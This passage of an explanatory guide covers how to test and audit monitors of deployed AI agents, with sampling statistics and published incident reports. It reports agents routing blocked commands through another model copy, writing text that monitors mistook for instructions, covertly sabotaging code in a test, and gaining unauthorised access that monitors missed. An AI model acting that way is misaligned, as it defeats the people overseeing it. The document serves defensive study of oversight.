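Comparing every pair of runs is impractical, since 100,000 runs make about 5 billion pairs. The shop can instead group runs that share an account, order, payment card or delivery address, and give the monitor a short history with each new trace, such as changes to the account over the past 30 days and any refunds. This grouping will still miss a fraudster who uses a new account and card each time, and it may make a family that shares an address look wrongly suspicious.

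Agents that start other agents raise the same problem. OpenAI found agents that got around restrictions by sending a blocked command through another copy of the model. The first agent's trace might show only a request for help, while the second agent's trace contains the forbidden action. The harness should give both traces a common identifier so that the monitor can read them together.

### How to test a monitor

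The simplest test compares the monitor's verdicts with those of people. Suppose two experienced staff members label 200 traces, settle their disagreements and find 40 violations. The monitor flags 30 of these and 10 of the other 160 traces. It agrees with the staff on 180 traces, or 90%, but this figure makes the monitor look better than it is, because one that never flagged anything would score 80%. Its miss rate is 10/40, or 25%, and its false alarm rate is 10/160, or about 6%.

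Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement for chance. If the monitor and the staff each flagged 20% of traces at random, they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of them, so

kappa = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69.

A monitor that never flagged anything would score 0, the same as chance. Staff must also label traces that the monitor passed, or they can't discover what it misses. Their labels can be wrong too, since a person can overlook an invented postcode that the monitor also missed.

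Violations are rare in ordinary traffic, so testers also plant known ones. The shop could add 30 altered traces to the monitor's queue without telling the reviewers which they are. This tests the reviewers as well as the monitor. If the pipeline catches all 30, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 9.5%, but only for violations like the planted ones. As with anomaly detectors, artificial cases can contain accidental clues that make them too easy to catch. OpenAI had an agent try to covertly sabotage changes to its code, and the monitor caught every attempt, but the company acknowledges that the test was unrealistically easy in many ways.

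A harder test for a monitor is to give the agent a secret task. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes a prototype in which an agent has to carry out a side task while it does a main task, and a monitor that expects only the main task has to notice the side task. METR also tested how much the agent's reasoning helped the monitor. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the relative strength of the agent and the monitor affected how accurately the monitor detected side tasks. So if the shop upgrades its agent but keeps an older, cheaper monitor, it should measure the monitor's miss rate again.

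Past incidents make more realistic test cases, but there are usually few of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. This scan relied on a model to search for the relevant transcripts and missed a set of them. When Anthropic scanned those too, it found a fourth incident.

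Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that had signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The first scan shows that a monitor can fail because nobody gave it the right traces to read. The second scan caught all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but a sample that small only gives an upper bound of 53% on the miss rate. That bound also assumes that the incidents were independent, and all four came from tests that the same outside company built.

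User reports can also help estimate the total number of violations, including those the monitor missed. OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, and others that they hadn't. Suppose the shop's customers report 20 real violations in a month, and the monitor had already flagged 16 of them, or 80%. Staff confirmed 80 of the monitor's flags that month, including those 16. If the monitor also catches 80% of unreported violations, there were 80/0.8 = 100 violations that month.

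That estimate will be too low if customers and the monitor tend to notice the same obvious cases. OpenAI accepts that its own comparison doesn't rule out subtler misbehaviour. The shop's customers also have little reason to report a duplicate refund.

### The monitor is also a model

A sceptic could object that using a language model as a monitor would only give the shop a second system that it can't fully test, because the monitor also writes free text and nobody can list everything it might produce.

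The usual reply is that the monitor has a much narrower job than the agent. The harness can accept only the four severity levels and send any other output to a person as an error. A tester then needs only one correct label per trace, and can run the monitor on thousands of stored traces without the risk of issuing a refund. The tester can use the results to measure the monitor's miss rate, which is far easier than deciding whether every possible conversation was good.

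This reply is right about the outputs, but the inputs are as varied as the agent's traces. A monitor that performs well on last month's cases may fail on a new kind of fraud. The reply also becomes weaker as monitors gain more freedom. OpenAI's October account describes a system with several layers:

1. Activation probes, which look for signs of particular behaviour in a model's internal activity.
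2. A model that reviews the agent's work.
3. An investigative agent.
4. A further automated investigation.
5. A human response.

An investigative agent may find evidence that a single reading would miss, but if it can use tools, it has an output space of its own.

The monitor and the agent may also share weaknesses, particularly if both run on the same model. If two monitors each miss 20% of violations, only 4% get past both when their errors are independent, but 20% do when both miss the same ones. Using a model from a different supplier probably helps, but the shop should measure how much the errors overlap. OpenAI plans to test whether its monitor could collude with the agent it monitors.

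An agent might also write text in its trace that the monitor mistakes for instructions, as OpenAI saw in a handful of cases. Rein therefore argues that developers should treat an agent's transcripts, reasoning and actions as untrusted input, and protect the systems that record and display them, which are critical to security. He notes that models are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour, and that those in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in their logs. The shop should store its logs where the agent can't edit or delete them.

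### Outside review of Anthropic's monitoring

Outsiders usually have to judge a company's monitoring from what the company publishes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment in the company's models is low. It says the company's safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known misalignment, and somewhat likely to do so if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive. These safeguards include monitoring after the fact and measures that block actions. The report also has a section on a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, according to thezvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*.

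In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic engaged them before announcing new arrangements for independent evaluators, so they didn't have the level of access that the announcement describes.

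The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it offers an informed opinion about the monitoring but does not measure how much the monitoring misses. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

### Scattered logs, late evidence, cost and privacy

In 2025, NIST gathered the wider obstacles to monitoring through three workshops and a review of 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that people across the field agree monitoring is needed, but validated methods and common terms are still at an early stage. The paper divides monitoring into six kinds: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. A model that reads the shop's traces covers parts of several of these, but it won't detect that the website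 is down or that elderly customers have given up on the chat.

Logging is difficult when an agent's work is spread across several companies' systems. For example, a shop's harness records the agent's conversation with a customer, while outside companies may handle payments, emails and identity checks. If the payment company's log shows a $60 refund but not which run caused it, the monitor can't confirm that the agent told the customer the truth about the refund. The shop can solve this by attaching the same run identifier to every call in a run, if the outside companies agree to store it.

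Even a complete log may not show whether the agent was right. A customer who lies about a broken kettle leaves the same trace as one who tells the truth, and the shop may learn of the lie only when the kettle turns up for sale online. The monitor's verdict was reasonable given the evidence it had, but the shop still lost $60. Staff should record such discoveries with the original trace, because these cases will be labeled as successes in a test set that leaves out what was learned after each run.

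Rao and colleagues also mention the difficulty of scaling up quickly and hiring people with the right skills. If a careful review by a strong model costs two cents a run, reviewing all 100,000 runs costs $2,000 a month. A cheaper model that costs a tenth of a cent a run could screen every run and pass the most suspicious 5% to the stronger one, for a total of $200. However, the stronger model would not review any problem runs that the cheaper one failed to flag. Rao and colleagues treat how often to monitor, and how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring, as open questions.

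Traces also contain names, addresses and sometimes more private details, such as a widow's account of her husband's death. The EU's data protection law requires the shop to keep only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs it. Before the monitor reads a trace, the shop can replace each postcode with a placeholder. It uses the same placeholder wherever that postcode appears, so the monitor can still check that the postcode in the identity call matches the one the customer gave. OpenAI says it designed its own monitoring system to reveal problems only in narrowly defined ways, to protect its users' privacy.

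### Logging and monitoring duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires logging and monitoring for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The system's provider and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider must also carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on how the system performs in use, according to a written plan. The provider must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them.

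The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026 for most of these systems. Amendments the EU agreed in 2026 moved it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws cover. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track and report serious incidents since 2 August 2025.

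The Act's logging and post-market monitoring duties don't apply to the shop's agent, because answering questions about parcels and refunds is not one of the high-risk uses. Those duties would apply from December 2027 if the shop also used the agent to assess whether customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments.

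## Auditing a sample of an agent's work

Staff auditing an agent should read the most suspect traces to find violations, but they need a random sample of traces to estimate how common violations are.

### Finding violations and counting them

The shop's detector misses 10% of violations and flags 2% of acceptable runs. It flags 2,088 runs a month, of which 90 are actual violations. Reading the same number of runs chosen at random would find about two violations.

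The flagged runs are unsuitable for estimating the violation rate, though. The rate among them is 4.3%, or 43 times the true rate, because the detector selects runs that look like violations. Dividing the 90 violations by all 100,000 runs gives 0.09%, but this is a minimum, since nobody has read the other 97,912 runs. The count also changes with the detector. If a retrained version missed half of all violations, staff would find 50 instead of 90, and the manager might think the agent had improved.

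Human reviewers at AI companies seem mostly to search for misbehaviour rather than estimate how often it happens. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) compiles figures from Anthropic's publications. The company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of these, which is at most about 0.0001% of the agents' activity. Those 50 are probably well chosen for finding serious misbehaviour. If staff instead read 50 random transcripts a week, a year without finding a violation would only show, by the rule of three, that the violation rate was below about 0.12%.

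A search guided by a monitor also has that monitor's blind spots. Claude Mythos 5 once uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, during a hacking test that was connected to the internet by mistake. When Anthropic later ran new monitors on the record of the incident, they missed the attack because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A reviewer who started with the traces those monitors rated most suspicious might never have reached this one, whereas a random sample would give it the same chance of being reviewed as any other.

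### What a sample of unflagged runs can show

Suppose the shop's staff read all 2,088 flagged runs, then 1,000 of the 97,912 unflagged runs, chosen at random. The extra reading takes 50 hours. Ten violations lie among the unflagged runs, and the chance that the sample misses all ten is about

(1 − 1,000/97,912)¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

So the sample finds one or more of the ten only about 10% of the time. The chance of missing every violation falls to 5% only when the unflagged runs contain about 292. If the sample is clean, the shop can therefore add the 90 violations already found and say with 95% confidence that the month had between 90 and about 382.

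That is a wide range, but without the sample there would be no upper limit. Reading 2,000 unflagged runs would lower that limit from 292 to about 145. Lowering it to ten would mean reading more than 25,000 runs, which would take about 1,270 hours.

Small audits are useful when failures are common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for auditing research done with AI, calculates that 17 audits a quarter have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if 25% of the work would fail. At the shop's failure rate of 0.1%, a 99% chance requires auditing about 4,600 random traces. The proposal lets auditors choose most of their cases, but recommends picking some at random or by organisational unit to track trends.

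*AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes agents that screen research papers and extract their results. The developers checked 30 papers at each step, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal study. A separate agent also audited the extracted results from 30 papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. Even if that agent was always right, up to 9.5% of papers could still contain such an error.

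### Random, stratified and risk-weighted samples

In a simple random sample, every run is equally likely to be chosen. If the shop read 3,088 runs chosen this way, it would expect to find about three violations. Its estimate of the monthly total would typically be off by about 56 violations (the standard error).

A stratified sample divides the runs into groups and samples each group separately. In its stratified audit, the shop reads every flagged run and about 1% of the others. This takes as much reading as the simple random sample, but the standard error is only about 31.

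To turn a sample with unequal chances into a fair estimate, the shop has to weight each run. Let aᵢ be the chance that run i enters the sample, and let yᵢ be 1 if the run is a violation and 0 if it isn't. Then

estimated number of violations = Σ yᵢ / aᵢ,

where the sum covers the runs that staff read. Horvitz and Thompson published this formula in 1952. A flagged run has a chance of 1 and counts once. An unflagged run has a chance of 1,000/97,912, so a violation found there counts as 97.9.

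The estimate is 90 when the unflagged sample is clean, as it usually is, and about 188 when the sample contains one violation. Over many repeats these estimates average exactly 100, which is what statisticians mean by unbiased, although no single month's estimate is 100.

Risk-weighted sampling gives runs that look more suspicious a higher chance of selection. Suppose 2,000 of the unflagged runs involve a gift card, and staff read 500 of these and 500 of the other 95,912. If eight of the ten missed violations involve gift cards, the chance of finding at least one violation rises from 10% to 90%. Each violation found among the gift-card runs counts as four in the estimate of the total, because staff read only a quarter of those runs.

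But if all ten are ordinary runs, the chance falls to 5%, and a clean sample allows about 573 violations instead of 292. The estimate is less precise but still unbiased, because the weights correct for a bad guess about where the risk lies. They can't correct for runs that had no chance of selection, such as unlogged runs. The shop must also record the selection chances when it draws the sample, because it may not be able to reconstruct them later.

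Anthropic similarly samples its internal traffic at different rates, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report. One monitor reads all the extended-thinking output from common agent software. Another reads 25% of impactful tool calls by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and 0.02% of everything else. At 0.2%, each violation found would represent 500 violations in that traffic. According to the commentary, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all took place in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

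In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) show how much the weights can matter. They tested scanners, language models that read agents' transcripts to find flaws in a benchmark, such as an answer left where the agent can find it. For each benchmark, they aimed to have people check 25 transcripts that a scanner had flagged and 25 that it hadn't.

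One scanner, running on GPT-5.4, looked for unclear instructions about the format of an answer. It missed an estimated 75% of cases, with a 95% interval from 49% to 87%. In the transcripts that people checked, they confirmed 20 cases, of which the scanner had flagged 14, a miss rate of 30%. The estimate is higher because people read only a small share of the unflagged transcripts, so each missed case they found was weighted to represent many others.

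The weighted miss rates ranged from 7% to 83% across the two scanner models and four kinds of flaw. The intervals around these rates are wide because Mohl and colleagues aimed for 100 confirmed cases of each flaw but found between 10 and 62. The people checking could also see the scanners' verdicts, which may have influenced their own.

### Correcting for the monitor's errors

If the shop has no time to read the flagged runs, it can try to work out the violation rate from the share of runs flagged. Let F be that share, π the violation rate, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. Some flags are violations and the rest are false alarms, so

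F = π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f.

Solving for the violation rate gives

π = (F − f) / (1 − m − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models' answers. The shop's detector flags 2.088% of runs, so the formula gives (0.02088 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.1 − 0.02) = 0.1%, the true rate.

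However, a small error in the false alarm rate changes the answer a lot. If that rate is 1.9% instead of 2%, the estimated violation rate doubles to about 0.2%. If the false alarm rate is 2.1%, the estimate is negative.

Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the uncertainty. For the shop, with N runs in the month, nᵥ violations and nₐ acceptable runs that people have labelled, the standard error is approximately the square root of

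[F(1 − F)/N + π²m(1 − m)/nᵥ + (1 − π)²f(1 − f)/nₐ] / (1 − m − f)².

Because π is tiny, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false alarm term, the last one in the square brackets. With 1,000 labelled acceptable runs, the estimate is 0.1%, plus or minus one percentage point. People would have to label about 75,000 acceptable runs, most of the month's log, just to measure the false alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points.

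Reading the flagged runs avoids this problem, because staff then know which flags are false. The total number of violations is 90/(1 − m), where m is the miss rate, which gives 100 violations if m is 10% and 180 if m is 50%.

The correction is much more useful for common events. Lee and colleagues describe a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. By their formula, the judge would give a score of 60% to a model that is right 50% of the time, and 84% to one that is right 90% of the time. In one case they describe, about 200 human-labelled answers are enough for a 95% interval less than ten points wide. They suggest labelling ten right and ten wrong answers first, then choosing the mix of the rest based on which error rate adds more uncertainty.

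The error rates also have to apply to the agent the shop is auditing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against measuring a judge's errors once and applying them to several models without justification. A new agent with a more confident tone might get more violations past the monitor, and the old miss rate would then make it look safer than it is. The paper asks anyone reporting such results to state whether the results are corrected, how the labelled sample was drawn, what uncertainty the intervals cover, and how often the judge errs.

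### Combining human and machine labels

A monitor can label every run but makes mistakes, while people label more reliably but can label only a few hundred runs. Prediction-powered inference, introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), combines both kinds of label. The paper also tested treating machine predictions as true, and the resulting confidence interval missed the correct value in all of its applications.

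The method works best for faults that are fairly common. Suppose the shop wants to know how often its agent gives a confusing reply. A model labels 20,000 runs and flags 12% of them. The model and human reviewers both label another 500 runs, chosen at random. The model flags 70 of these (14%), and the reviewers find 50 confusing (10%). The model overstates the rate by four percentage points, so the estimate is 12% − 4% = 8%. The human labels alone would give an estimate of 10%, but the model's labels show that the 500 runs happened to include more suspect ones than usual.

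*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a general formula. With M for the share that the model flags among the 20,000 runs, M′ for its share among the 500, and H for the human share among the 500,

estimate = λM + (H − λM′).

The weight on the machine labels is λ. It is 1 in the calculation above, and with λ = 0 the estimate uses only human labels. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased even if the model's labels are consistently wrong in one direction, because M and M′ cancel out on average.

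*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) describes a way to choose the weight from the data and reports that the result is essentially never worse than using human labels alone. Suppose the model flagged 45 of the 50 runs that people found confusing. The best weight is then about 0.62, and the estimate is 8.8%, give or take 1.8 points. With human labels alone, the margin is 2.6 points, and people would have to read about 1,000 runs to reduce it to 1.8.

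The gain depends on how informative the machine labels are. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that if they carry no information, the method needs as many human labels as ordinary sampling. The shop's machine labels for rare violations come close to this case. Since 96% of the detector's flags are false, combining them with a random sample in this way would save less than 4% of the human reading. The shop would do far better to read everything the detector flags and sample the rest.

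### Checking the results every week

Suppose the shop reads 250 random traces a week, adds them to its running total and recalculates a 95% interval for the violation rate. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate if staff calculate it once, at a sample size they chose beforehand. If they recalculate it every week, the chance that at least one interval has missed the true rate rises to about 14% after five weeks, 19% after ten and 32% after fifty, using the usual normal approximation. A manager who keeps checking until the interval falls below the shop's limit will eventually succeed, even if the true rate is exactly at the limit.

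A sequential test lets the shop look as often as it likes. It can work like a bet. Suppose the shop wants to show that its violation rate is below 1%. It starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the rate is at least 1%. Each clean trace multiplies its money by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each violation multiplies it by 0.1. If the rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1,

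so the shop can't expect to make money. If the rate is higher, it can expect to lose. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville shows that a player who starts such a game with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The shop can therefore stop as soon as it has $20 and reject the claim with 95% confidence.

This takes 332 clean traces. A test whose size the shop fixes in advance takes 299, so being able to check the results at any time requires reading about 11% more traces. If one violation turns up, the shop needs 586 clean traces instead, but it doesn't have to start again.

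The shop can run a similar bet against every possible rate. The rates that no bet has yet rejected form an interval, and the series of these intervals is called a confidence sequence. There is at least a 95% chance that every interval in the sequence contains the true rate. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* credits Darling and Robbins with introducing the idea in 1967. That 2026 paper applies it to auditing data labels, and its method typically reached the target precision with substantially fewer audits than other methods that allow stopping at any time.

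A month's log holds a finite number of traces, so each one that staff read leaves fewer unknown. In *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020), Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed intervals for this situation. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) mentions election audits as a practical use, where a tighter sequence lets officials decide sooner. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) extends the approach to samples in which some items are more likely to be drawn than others.

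*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) combines confidence sequences with machine scores and selective human audits. The chance of auditing a run can depend on its machine score and on all earlier findings, as long as that chance is known and used to weight the result. After finding a violation in one gift-card run, the shop could therefore start reading more of them mid-month and still have a valid confidence interval.

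If the shop changes the agent, it has to start a new sequence, just as it would restart a count of clean tests.

### When reviewers disagree

All these calculations assume a person's label is correct, but two people who read the same trace sometimes disagree. They tend to agree on whether an agent finished its task. In *Hippo* (2026), two people labelled a stratified sample of 200 traces from a web agent and agreed on 195, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.95. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a second person relabelled 30% of the runs from three computer-use agents, and kappa was between 0.77 and 0.88.

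People agree less on what went wrong. For *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students each classified 50 unsafe runs. They matched the benchmark's final labels about 85% of the time on the source of the risk, but only 60% to 72% of the time on the type of failure. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports an initial kappa of only 0.3 to 0.4 for detailed failure types, largely because of ambiguous borderline cases. Training reviewers together can help. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports five rounds of agreement studies on a stratified sample of 50 runs from 800, with a kappa of 0.85 in the last round. Reviewers still agreed less on failures that required judging the agent's thinking than on those that left concrete evidence, such as code that contradicted the agent's report.

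Raw agreement can overstate how reliable reviewers are, just as it can for a monitor. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), two reviewers agreed on 97.4% of their decisions about whether to accept annotations, but each had accepted about 97% of the annotations, so kappa was only 0.59. The shop's reviewers would have the same problem, since almost every run they read is acceptable.

The agreement rate also depends on which runs the auditor picks. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) describes an audit of 300 runs by coding agents. The sample included all 117 high-risk runs and favoured medium-risk runs that involved losses or changes to a system. Reviewers' risk ratings matched those of a fixed rule 92.7% of the time, but the paper cautions that this figure doesn't carry over to other settings.

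Even a careful reviewer can distort the shop's estimate. If she wrongly marks 0.5% of acceptable runs as violations, she will report about five false violations in the sample of 1,000 unflagged runs. Each counts as 97.9 violations in the estimate, so together they add about 490 to a true total of 100. A second person should therefore read every run she reports, which takes only a few minutes because there are few of them.

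Missed violations are harder to find, because they lie among the hundreds of runs that she passed. If she overlooks 20% of violations, a clean sample allows for about 365 violations among the unflagged runs instead of 292. Mohl and colleagues account for such misses by reading 75 transcripts instead of 59 to show that a flaw affects less than 5% of them. The shop could have a second person reread a random 100 of the runs she passed, without seeing her labels or the monitor's. If the two keep disagreeing about cases like the widow's coat, the specification is probably unclear, and the shop should decide how the agent should handle such cases before counting them as violations or as passes.
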